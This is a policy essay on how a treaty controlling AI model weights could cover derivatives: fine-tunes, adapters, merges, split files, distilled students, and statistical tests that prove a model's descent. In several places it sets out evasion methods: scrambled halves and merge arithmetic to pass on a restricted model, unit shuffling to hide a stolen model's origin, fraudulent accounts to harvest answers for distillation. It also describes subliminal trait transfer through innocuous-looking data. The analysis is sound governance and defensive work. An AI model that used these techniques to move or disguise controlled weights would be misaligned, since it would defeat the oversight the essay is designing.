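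### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Uploaders can name the model they started from, and the paper uses these statements to build family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from the original, 5 by fine-tuning and 13 by quantisation. Only two of these, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own.

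Many trees are broad and shallow like this one, though some reach nearly 40 generations. The study counted 191,072 links from a parent to a model fine-tuned from it. About 41,000 of the fine-tuned models (21%) also had a recorded grandparent, and 11,000 (6%) had a great-grandparent. A treaty that covered only direct derivatives of an original would miss about a fifth of the fine-tuned models.

Which kind of derivative is most common depends on whether one counts files or downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to models fine-tuned on examples, 16% to models that had further pre-training and only 4% to quantised copies. But outsiders make many quantised copies. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report by the site, mentions 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on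 ordinary computers. Qwen's own team had published 54 of them. Laufer and colleagues report that merged models are much rarer than the other kinds.

Qwen has become the most common starting point for new fine-tuned models and adapters. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts its share at 1% in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026, but describes its steady level since May 2025 as 40% or more. The report's count excludes GGUF conversions and models with five or fewer downloads. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August 2026, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. Some of the gap may come from models on other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Treaty members would get similarly incompatible totals unless they first agreed on what to count.

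They would also need a large staff. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's estimate that people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. If each one took an inspector a working day, the Qwen family alone would keep about 330 inspectors busy.

Licences offer a rough test of whether obligations pass from a model to its descendants. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 15% of them. The changes were mostly from restrictive to permissive terms. Google's Gemma licence restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has these conditions. The researchers suspect that developers' preference for openness outweighs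 their fear of enforcement.

A 15% loss at one step compounds over generations. If each link changed the licence independently at that rate, only 44% of models five generations down would have kept the same terms throughout. A child model's description is also about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have descriptions with wording that marks them as automatically generated. Treaty duties should therefore depend on a model's descent, whatever the uploader writes in the licence field. The family trees include only the parents that uploaders chose to name, so officials would need statistical tests of the weights when an uploader leaves that field blank.

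### Adapters

A low-rank adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer's weights:

W' = W + BA

If W is an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix and the adapter has rank 16, A reduces the layer's 8,192 inputs to 16 numbers, and B expands those into the layer's 8,192 outputs. Together A and B contain 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the 67 million in W.

The product BA has as many entries as W, so this small file can change all 67 million weights. The changes aren't independent, since they all come from the same 262,144 numbers, but they are often enough to adapt a model to a new task. Raschka (2026), in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, describes BTL-3, a rank-32 adapter that tunes a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming and using software tools. He calls its benchmark results "really strong".

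The conversion can also be reversed. Anyone with both W' and W can subtract W from W' and split the result into two thin matrices, apart from rounding errors. A developer can therefore convert between an adapter and a complete model with very little computing. If a treaty treated the two differently, developers would deliver whichever had the lighter duties.

A rule could cover the adapter alone, the pair of adapter and base, or the instructions for combining them. Covering the adapter alone is easy to administer because hosting sites can see the file. But an adapter is too small to meet a size threshold, and inspectors can't tell what it does until they run it with its base. A rule on the pair covers anyone who can use the result, but it misses a supplier who sends only the adapter and lets customers download the base themselves. The instructions are hardly worth regulating, because they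 take up only a few lines and standard software already carries them out. In the United States, banning them would also raise the same free-speech problem as the old controls on encryption code.

If the recipient of an adapter has the base model or can easily get it, I would treat the adapter as though its supplier had delivered the combined model. An adapter that removes the refusals from Kimi K3 would count as a version of K3 without refusals. An adapter for a closed model would need little protection as long as outsiders lack the base. But if the base leaked, every adapter made for it would immediately become usable, so developers should record where those adapters are. Officials would also have to assess related adapters together, because two adapters of rank 8 can add up to one of rank 16, and each may look harmless when tested separately.

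### Merged models

As a formula, the weighted average of two models A and B is

W_M = αW_A + (1 − α)W_B

With α = 0.3, a weight that is 0.20 in A and 0.10 in B becomes 0.13. The parents must have the same architecture, and the merged model usually works well only if both descend from the same base model. If different duties apply to A and B, the merged model could be subject to a share of each parent's duties, the strictest ones or all of them.

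*A share.* Apart from being arbitrary, proportional accounting of the kind used for uranium would be easy to exploit. Suppose a developer publishes a mixture of 1% of a secret model A and 99% of a public model B. Anyone can undo the merge:

W_A = (W_M − 0.99 W_B) / 0.01

The weight from the example becomes 0.101 in the mixture, and the formula gives back (0.101 − 0.099) / 0.01 = 0.20. Because of rounding, the recovered copy of A will be rough if the developer stores the mixture at 16 bits per weight, but close to exact at 32 bits. A treaty that assigned 1% of A's duties to the mixture, or exempted small shares, would let a developer hand over all of A.

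*Applying the strictest duty* works when the duties differ only in degree, for instance if A must be secured to RAND's security level SL2 and B to SL4. It is less helpful if A may not be sent abroad without consent and B must be inspected every year, since neither duty is stricter than the other. Choosing the stricter duty of each kind comes close to applying every duty.

The remaining rule, that a merged model inherits the duties of *all* its parents, is simple, but some duties conflict. Parent A's licence might require anyone who distributes a derivative to publish it under the same open terms, while the treaty forbids publishing parent B. Nobody could then lawfully distribute the merged model, although its maker could keep it. That seems acceptable, since the maker chose both parents.

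The drawback of inheriting every parent's duties is that the number of ancestors can double with each round of merging. After ten rounds, a model could have 1,024 original ancestors, and it would inherit duties if even one of them were covered. Laufer and colleagues expect that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all models on Hugging Face may end up in one connected network. Two models in that network could share a merged child without either inheriting from the other, but a treaty would still need a way to exempt remote descendants. An agreed body could release a merged model from a parent's duties once its developer had shown that it lacks the dangerous ability and that nobody can recover the parent from it.

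Developers also combine models without averaging them, for example by building one model's image-processing component into another. According to the National Law Review, South Korea reportedly dropped Naver from its national model programme for relying on pre-trained components that weren't independent. The Korean government wanted domestic technology, so its standard may be too strict for a safety treaty, but the duties attached to a borrowed component could carry over to the new model, as with a merged parent.

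### Fragments and the smallpox rule

Large models usually run in pieces on separate accelerators. Spread evenly over 64 accelerators, Kimi K3 would take up about 24 gigabytes on each. The accelerators can be in different countries. Suppose three states each hosted 31 of K3's 93 layers. None would have a working model, but together they could run one by passing on the intermediate results, without sending any weights across a border. In an ordinary model of K3's width, those results would amount to 7,168 numbers per token at each border, or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. The model would run more slowly than in a single building.

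A developer can also publish only the difference between a new model's weights and those of a published base model. In 2023, the makers of Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, did this to comply with Meta's licence. Users had to get LLaMA separately and add the two sets of weights together. If the base model is public, anyone with the difference file can reconstruct the new model, even though the file doesn't contain a complete model.

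Public health rules for the smallpox virus also cover fragments of it. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may hold the virus. *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory*, a virology article, explains that under World Health Organization (WHO) rules, no other laboratory may hold more than 20% of its genome. Smaller fragments are allowed, and Miller, in *7 recommendations on smallpox*, reported on a WHO committee's plan to release up to 20% of the genome to approved laboratories for research. WHO also forbids smallpox DNA in any laboratory that holds a live virus of the same genus. These rules are recommendations, and in 2015 an expert group convened by WHO urged governments to back them with national law.

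Even for DNA, the cap has gaps, since five laboratories could each hold a different fifth of the smallpox genome. *Killing a Killer*, an article on the future of the remaining stocks, points out that nobody has defined a "legal" smallpox sequence, although related viruses have some nearly identical genes. Model families pose the same difficulty, since a model and a fine-tuned version of it may have almost the same weights.

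A 20% cap on weights would do much worse, as these examples show.

| What somebody holds | Share of the original | Under a 20% cap | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of K3's 93 layers | about 19% of the layers | allowed | no |
| qtum's compressed K3, compared with K3 at 16 bits per weight | about 10% of the bytes | allowed | yes |
| The rank-16 adapter from the earlier example | 0.4% of the numbers | allowed | yes, with the base |
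| One of two scrambled halves | 100% of the bytes | forbidden | no, without the other |

To make the scrambled halves, a developer combines every bit of the file with a random bit, then sends the result to one site and the random bits to another. Each half is as large as the original and is random noise on its own, but anyone who gets both can restore the model exactly. The cap would forbid either half, but a developer could cut each into five pieces and give the ten pieces to ten different holders. Joining the files takes one command, unlike reassembling DNA fragments, which takes laboratory skill.

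A cap could still serve WHO's other purpose of letting outsiders do research. A developer might give approved researchers a fifth of a closed model's layers to study without the full security duties. Every researcher should get the same layers, so that pooling their copies would not give them more of the model.

### The file, the runnable combination or the ability to reconstruct

These cases suggest three possible units for a treaty.

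| Unit | Who has duties | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| The file | whoever holds a file of covered weights | hold an adapter, a difference file or a scrambled half |
| The runnable combination | whoever controls all the parts needed to run the model | leave the parts with separate holders until someone needs them |
| The ability to reconstruct | whoever could assemble the weights | leave the last stage of training to the recipient |

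Files are the easiest to register and inspect, and a rule on files is enough for a company that stores its model in the ordinary way. A rule on any combination of parts that can run as a model would be closer to the danger. Customs law has a similar rule, which counts a bicycle shipped in parts as a bicycle. WHO's ban on keeping smallpox DNA near related live viruses also targets a combination. A treaty could likewise forbid a site from holding both scrambled halves of a covered model unless it met the full security requirements. But three states that each held a third of the layers would escape such a rule unless the treaty treated holders who act together as one.

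A test based on the ability to reconstruct a model is the hardest to evade, but also the easiest to define too broadly, because anyone with an internet connection can reconstruct a derivative if both the base and the difference are public. The duty should therefore fall on whoever supplies the missing part, and officials should treat every recipient as already having any published weights. Under that rule, sending a difference file for a public base counts as sending the whole model, but sending an adapter for a secret base doesn't.

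The definition must also exclude training a model from scratch, or it would cover every laboratory with enough chips. Limiting it to copying and arithmetic would be too narrow, because a developer could evade it by delivering a checkpoint from just before the end of training, along with the remaining data and instructions. Members could set a compute allowance, such as 1% of the compute used to train the original, and treat any model that a recipient could complete within that allowance as already delivered.

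Smallpox control has moved in a similar direction. In 2018, Canadian researchers published a method for building the related horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Two of them conceded in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (Noyce and Evans, 2018) that synthetic biology compromises efforts to control the virus by securing known stocks. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes how the American government and DNA suppliers then looked for ways to strengthen the screening of orders. The nearest equivalent for models would be for cloud companies to check customers who rent enough chips to assemble and run a covered model, although a customer running an eight-chip version of K3 would be hard to notice.

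## Distillation: how abilities pass without weights

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. A check on who assembles a covered model would not flag this. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how well distillation works when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. American companies and agencies have since accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of distilling American models. A treaty on weights has to settle whether its duties pass from teacher to student.

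### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries, and software then picks one. Suppose a teacher model is given the text "The patient has a fever and a" and assigns 60% to "cough", 25% to "rash", 10% to "headache", and 5% to all other tokens combined.

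A developer with access to all these probabilities can train the student to reproduce them. At each position, training reduces the quantity

L = −Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v)

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. From a single example, the student learns that "cough" is likely, "rash" is possible and "violin" is not.

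A developer with only the teacher's text sees one word, such as "cough", and trains the student to make it more likely by reducing −log p_S("cough"). If the teacher completed the same sentence many times, it would write "cough" in about 60% of its answers and "rash" in 25%, so the average of −log p_S over the words it wrote would be L. Training on text therefore minimizes the same loss on average but needs more examples. The full list of probabilities takes 200 kilobytes at 16 bits each, whereas one recorded word takes about 2 bytes.

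Full probabilities are hard to use for distillation unless both models split text into the same tokens. Usually only someone who holds the weights can get these probabilities, because APIs reveal few of them or none. Good security for weights therefore largely prevents this kind of distillation, but it does not prevent distillation from text, which requires only an account and a list of questions.

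### DeepSeek's students

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) documents a case in detail. DeepSeek used R1 to generate about 800,000 samples, many of them long worked solutions to problems in mathematics and programming. It then fine-tuned six smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta on this text alone, although it held R1's weights. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and a programming test (LiveCodeBench).

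| Model | Base | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Math | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 14 billion | Qwen2.5 | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | Qwen2.5 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
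| Student, 70 billion | Llama 3.3 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Guo and colleagues say the students beat the ordinary chat versions of their base models, but their table of results omits those versions. An Alibaba mathematics model of the previous generation, also with 7 billion parameters, gives a rough idea of the starting point. It solved 7.9% of the AIME problems, while the student of that size solved 55.5%.

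They also ran a better-controlled comparison, in which they trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason without a teacher. They used more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This version solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version.

The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o at mathematics but did much worse on science and programming, so a small student may acquire only some of its teacher's abilities.

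The students also cost little to make. Guo and colleagues put the cost of creating the samples at 10,000 dollars. The samples average about 5,400 tokens each and total 4.3 billion. By the 6PD approximation, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them for three passes takes about 2.5 × 10^21 operations, which costs around 3,400 dollars at the chip speed and price of the earlier examples. Alibaba had trained the base model on up to 18 trillion tokens, so distillation added less than 0.1% to its training. Under the European one-third rule, the student would count as a trivially modified Qwen model. The distillation clause in the first version of New York's RAISE Act would not have covered it either, because the clause had a minimum of 5 million dollars.

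This student descends from both Qwen, whose weights it started with, and R1, whose outputs it was trained on. A family tree of base models, like those on Hugging Face, would list it under Qwen, and comparing weights would presumably also link it to Qwen. Neither method would identify R1 as the source of the abilities that distinguish it from other Qwen models.

R1 also has mixed ancestry. Its weights derive from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Guo and colleagues concede that some web pages in that data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic data at that stage, but this statement does not cover later training.

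### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

The dispute over distillation concerns models whose owners don't allow it, not DeepSeek's distillation of its own model. In January 2025, days after R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. According to the legal website Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in a letter dated 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting outputs. The letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, also describes Chinese developers using "third-party routers" to evade restrictions.

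Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported over 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. It linked the accounts to the three companies through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce training data much like R1's samples. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

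MiniMax's alleged collection is 16 times as large as the set of samples used to train the models distilled from R1, so it could plausibly have changed a model a great deal. DeepSeek's is less than a fifth the size of that set, but about three times what Stanford used for Alpaca. These comparisons are rough, because an exchange may be a short grading task or a long solution. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and no outsider is known to have checked its logs. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the Chinese companies' gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that Anthropic cannot quantify them precisely.

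Anthropic concedes that distillation is a legitimate method and that leading developers routinely distil their own models. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Computer Weekly points out that American developers are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission.

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made distillation a more urgent issue in Washington. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the release had packed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. Senior American officials said they would investigate Chinese companies over distillation and might sanction them for stealing intellectual property.

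On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied that the threats had no factual or legal basis. It argued that Chinese models had come out at nearly the same time as the leading American ones, and that some were already ahead. It also claimed, without naming any, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and promised "all necessary measures" against any substantive harm to China's interests. The timing argument is weak if a distillation campaign can switch to a new model within a day, as Anthropic says MiniMax's did.

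On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI backed the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names the three companies Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies estimate that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

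Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Most of the other models on that list also came out after R1's first release, so they could only have influenced later updates. Its list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

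The agencies also say Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable came out only the month before K3 and was switched off for much of that time, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only late in K3's training. None of this rules out the campaigns, but the advisory's entries on each company list models and abilities without logs or account records, so the advisory adds less to Anthropic's evidence than readers might expect from the agencies' names.

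The American threats became more specific. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions were "on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. He also mentioned the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories by late October. It also notes that the disclosures still don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI.

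### Traces of a teacher

Anthropic and the agencies rely largely on signs that someone is collecting a model's answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs from the advisory, including round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and coordinated behaviour across many accounts. These signs can show who asked the questions, but an inspector would need training records or traces in the model itself to prove that it learned from the answers.

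One candidate is "subliminal learning", an odd effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only answers made up entirely of numbers, fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of them, and asked the student for its favourite animal. In one setting, a student whose teacher had been told to love wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training.

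Cloud and colleagues found that such traits pass mainly when the teacher and student share a base model. This is probably because the two models start with the same weights, so training on the teacher's numbers pushes the student's weights in a similar direction. The effect is therefore poor evidence in most disputes between companies. DeepSeek's student models, for example, were built on Qwen and Llama bases, which their teacher did not share.

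Nief and colleagues found further limits. The effect depended on the rank of the adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. When they removed those instructions for the test, the wolf student's rate fell from 50% to 13%. Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning works, so these results may not carry over to its models, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect most consistently.

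Even when a trait passes, it may not identify the teacher. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), each teacher was given a preference for one of 30 colours, and training a student on a teacher's outputs sometimes strengthened the student's preference for a different colour more than for the teacher's. Subliminal learning may matter more to a treaty as a hazard within a single company than as a way to identify a model's teacher. If a laboratory trains a new model on the answers of an older one with the same base, the new model may pick up some of the older one's traits even after the laboratory filters out dangerous text.

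A student model's writing style may also help identify its teacher. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues reported in 2025 that overlap in wording was an unreliable guide to a student's teacher, but that students reproduced their teachers' habitual sentence patterns. Their method chose from a known list of possible teachers, which an inspector may not have. A model can also pick up ChatGPT's style from ChatGPT text on web pages.

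A developer can leave a stronger trace by marking its model's outputs. In a common scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary is split into "green" and "red" halves at each step, and the model chooses green words slightly more often. Readers don't notice the difference, but a student model trained on enough marked text acquires the same preference. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could detect this preference in an open-weight student with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5% of its training text was marked.

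The error rates depend heavily on how much text an inspector can sample. Suppose an innocent model picks green words 50% of the time and a student picks them 51% of the time. In 100,000 words, the student would produce about 1,000 extra green words, while chance would typically add or remove about 158. If the words are independent, an inspector who tolerates one false alarm per million innocent models would catch about 94% of such students. With only 10,000 words, the inspector would catch fewer than 1% at the same false alarm rate.

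Paraphrasing the answers before training on them would probably weaken the mark. The test also can't show how a model acquired its preference, so a developer that had only crawled the web might fail it if marked answers are common on public pages.

### Whether treaty duties should follow outputs

Australia's conditions on uranium also cover anything derived from it, and a treaty could similarly treat models distilled from a regulated model as its descendants. But the web contains so much AI-generated text that, if any training on a model's outputs counted, most new models would count as descendants of most popular ones.

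Setting a minimum amount of model-generated training text would not help. The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 learned from 4.3 billion tokens of its output. If just 1% of DeepSeek-V3-Base's training text came from other companies' models, that would be 148 billion tokens, about 35 times as many, so a threshold low enough to cover the distilled models would also cover a model trained on ordinary web crawls.

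The definition would therefore have to depend on how the developer got the outputs. It could cover answers that the developer obtained by querying the teacher or bought in bulk from people who had. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes purchases of other people's conversations as much harder to stop than direct collection. Proof would also be difficult. A laboratory under inspection can show its training records, but if a laboratory refuses, other members would have only the kind of evidence Anthropic published.

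A second option is to regulate the large-scale collection of model outputs, which would act before the abilities pass to another model. A cap on each account would not work, because Anthropic's figures imply an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach within weeks. Providers of covered models would instead have to verify customers, link related accounts and share what they find.

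The signs of distillation are imperfect, since a company's automated customer service also runs around the clock. The agencies suggest that providers secretly switch suspected distillers to weaker models, which could be dangerous if a suspect turned out to be a hospital. Providers also cannot count the questions people put to a published model that they run on their own machines.

The treaty could instead regulate a student by its own abilities, regardless of its teacher. The same rule would apply to a developer that reached those abilities independently. It would also address Anthropic's worry that distilled models lack their teachers' safeguards, if assessors assumed the student had none, as they would for any open release. But the rule would apply only after the student had acquired the abilities. Distillation also takes too little compute for compute thresholds to identify which students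 to test, so developers would have to report strong results on agreed tests.

The table applies these three options to ordinary and less ordinary cases.

| Case | Students count as descendants | Limit on mass collection | Student's own abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory distils its own covered model | covered | no effect | covered if dangerous |
| A rival collects 13 million answers through false accounts | covered, if anyone can prove it | covered, if the provider links the accounts | covered if dangerous |
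| A company distils a published covered model on its own machines | covered, if anyone can prove it | no effect | covered if dangerous |
| A clinic trains an appointment assistant on 50,000 answers from a covered model | covered | probably below the limit | no duty |
| A developer trains on a web crawl full of AI text | covered, unless the definition excludes it | no effect | covered if dangerous |

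Leaving distillation out of the treaty would be simplest and would be reasonable for harmless abilities, but for dangerous ones it could undermine the controls on weights. R1's 32-billion-parameter student reached 91% of its teacher's score on AIME and 87% on the other two tests, with about a twentieth of the parameters. A state that couldn't lawfully receive a covered model's weights might still get much of the model's ability by buying its answers and training another model on them.

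Duties based on the student model's own abilities seem the best foundation, because they don't require anyone to prove where those abilities came from. The duties that come with offering access to a closed covered model should also include looking for mass collection of its outputs. Counting students as descendants makes sense when one company controls both models and its records show how it trained the student. Without that rule, a laboratory could distil a covered model into a new file and claim that the duties applied only to the old one.

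## Proving descent: the Huawei Pangu dispute and tests of lineage

If a treaty's duties extend to a model's descendants, someone must be able to prove descent when a developer denies it. A distilled student is hard to trace to its teacher, but a model built from another model's weights usually keeps measurable signs of them. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed to have found such signs in a model from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. Its evidence was weaker than it looked, and researchers at Stanford had already published a better test.

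### The accusation against Huawei

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built this 72-billion-parameter model from Qwen2.5-14B, Alibaba's published 14-billion-parameter model. The paper lists six names, but Zhang (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, describes its author as an unnamed person who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

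In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), Yoon, Chun and colleagues allege "upcycling", in which a developer copies blocks of an ordinary model several times to serve as the experts of a larger one, then continues training. The group compared the models' attention layers, which relate the words in a text to one another, because these can carry over with little change. For each of the four weight matrices in every attention layer, the group calculated the standard deviation of the entries, a measure of their spread. A model with 48 layers gives four lists of 48 numbers. The group rescaled each list to the same mean and spread, then correlated Pangu's lists with Qwen's.

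The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927. A perfect match would be 1. Most pairs in a comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Zhang reports that the group also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's code that named Alibaba's Qwen team.

Huawei denied the claim on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). It also said its team had followed the usual standards when using other open-source code. Such reuse could explain the copyright notice, because a developer can use Alibaba's code for running a model without using Alibaba's weights. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

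### Weaknesses of the correlation

The method does recognise some real descendants. Yoon and colleagues tested it on a model that Nvidia had fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 and on a Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller one. In both cases, the parent's and child's curves stayed close together.

It is much less clear how often unrelated models match. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues treat as natural variation among models that share infrastructure and methods. Pangu's 0.927 is only slightly higher. If Huawei's engineers trained Pangu from scratch with methods like Alibaba's, those methods could explain some of the resemblance.

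Twelve models also make only 66 pairs, and these are not independent because they share models. Even 66 independent comparisons with no false matches would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 4.5%. The layers are not separate pieces of evidence either, because neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other. Two smooth curves that both rise towards the last layers will correlate whatever their origin.

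Part of the argument is circular. Yoon and colleagues cite Pangu's 13 trillion tokens of training (15 trillion in their conclusion) as evidence that the fingerprint survives very long retraining. That follows only if Pangu descends from Qwen, which is what they set out to prove. The correlation was a good reason to look more closely at Pangu, but it didn't establish where the weights came from.

### A test with a known error rate

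A sound test needs to specify what to expect if two models are independent. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) start from the hypothesis that the two models were trained from separate random starting weights. They then calculate how unlikely the observed resemblance would be if that were true.

Their baseline comes from the order of a model's hidden units, the thousands of processing units inside each layer. Anyone can rearrange these units without changing the model's outputs. If two developers train models separately, the fifth unit in one model is no more likely to resemble the fifth unit in the other than to resemble any other unit there. But fine-tuning leaves the units where they were, so the fifth unit of a fine-tuned model still looks most like the fifth unit of its parent.

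The simplest version of the test measures the distance between the two models' weights, then shuffles the hidden units of one model 99 times and measures again after each shuffle. If the models are independent, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to give the smallest distance, so the original order has a 1% chance of doing so. A p-value of 0.01 means that independent training would produce a match at least this close once in a hundred times. The probability that the models are independent also depends on how common hidden descent is, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that this probability is 1%.

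A faster version pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and checks how well the pairing follows the original order. With ten hidden units, independent models would produce a perfectly ordered pairing once in 3.6 million times. Real models have thousands of units in each of dozens of layers, so the p-values for related models can be extremely small. The table compares several models with the Llama 2 model of the same size.

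| Model | Relation to Llama 2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 7 billion | trained separately | 0.60 |
| Amber, 7 billion | trained separately | 0.36 |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | fine-tuned | below 10^-307 |
| Llemma, 7 billion | fine-tuned from Code Llama | below 10^-307 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | trained separately | 0.57 |
| miqu, 70 billion | leaked Mistral model | below 10^-307 |

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and detected all 69 related pairs. The result for miqu is consistent with that model's known history.

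They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four stages with four versions of the test. One of the 16 resulting p-values was 0.027, and the rest were above 0.05. About one in twenty comparisons of unrelated models falls below 0.05 by chance, so an inspector who relied on that one result might have wrongly called it proof of copying.

The guarantee against false alarms holds as long as one of the two models was trained in the ordinary way, with an algorithm that treats all hidden units alike. An accuser who trained the suspected parent this way can rely on the guarantee without trusting the accused developer.

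### Fine-tuning, pruning and disguise

This test can identify a model's parent even after long retraining. Llemma had 750 billion tokens of training on top of Llama 2's 2 trillion, or 37.5% more. That exceeds the European one-third threshold, although more than one developer contributed to the added training. A regulator could therefore treat a heavily retrained model as new and still prove which model it came from.

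Deliberate disguise is a bigger problem, because a developer who fine-tunes a stolen model can then defeat the basic test with almost no effort by shuffling the model's hidden units. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this case. In most current language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and the model multiplies their results together. Anyone who reorders the units has to reorder both sets in the same way, or the model stops working. The second test pairs up the units of two models twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree when the models are related.

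This test has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, but on 141 unrelated pairs of models its results were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. To simulate someone trying hard to hide a model's origin, the researchers replaced each of the 32 main processing blocks of Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2, one at a time. Each replacement was twice as wide as the original block and was trained from scratch to imitate it. The test still linked every replacement to Llama 2.

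The test also works on pruned models, which developers have made smaller by cutting parts out. Meta made the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 by pruning an 8-billion-parameter model, keeping 28 of its 32 blocks and 8,192 of the 14,336 hidden units in each. Zhu and colleagues identified which blocks Meta had probably kept. Because the test compares models with different architectures block by block, inspectors could presumably use it to check Pangu's experts against Qwen.

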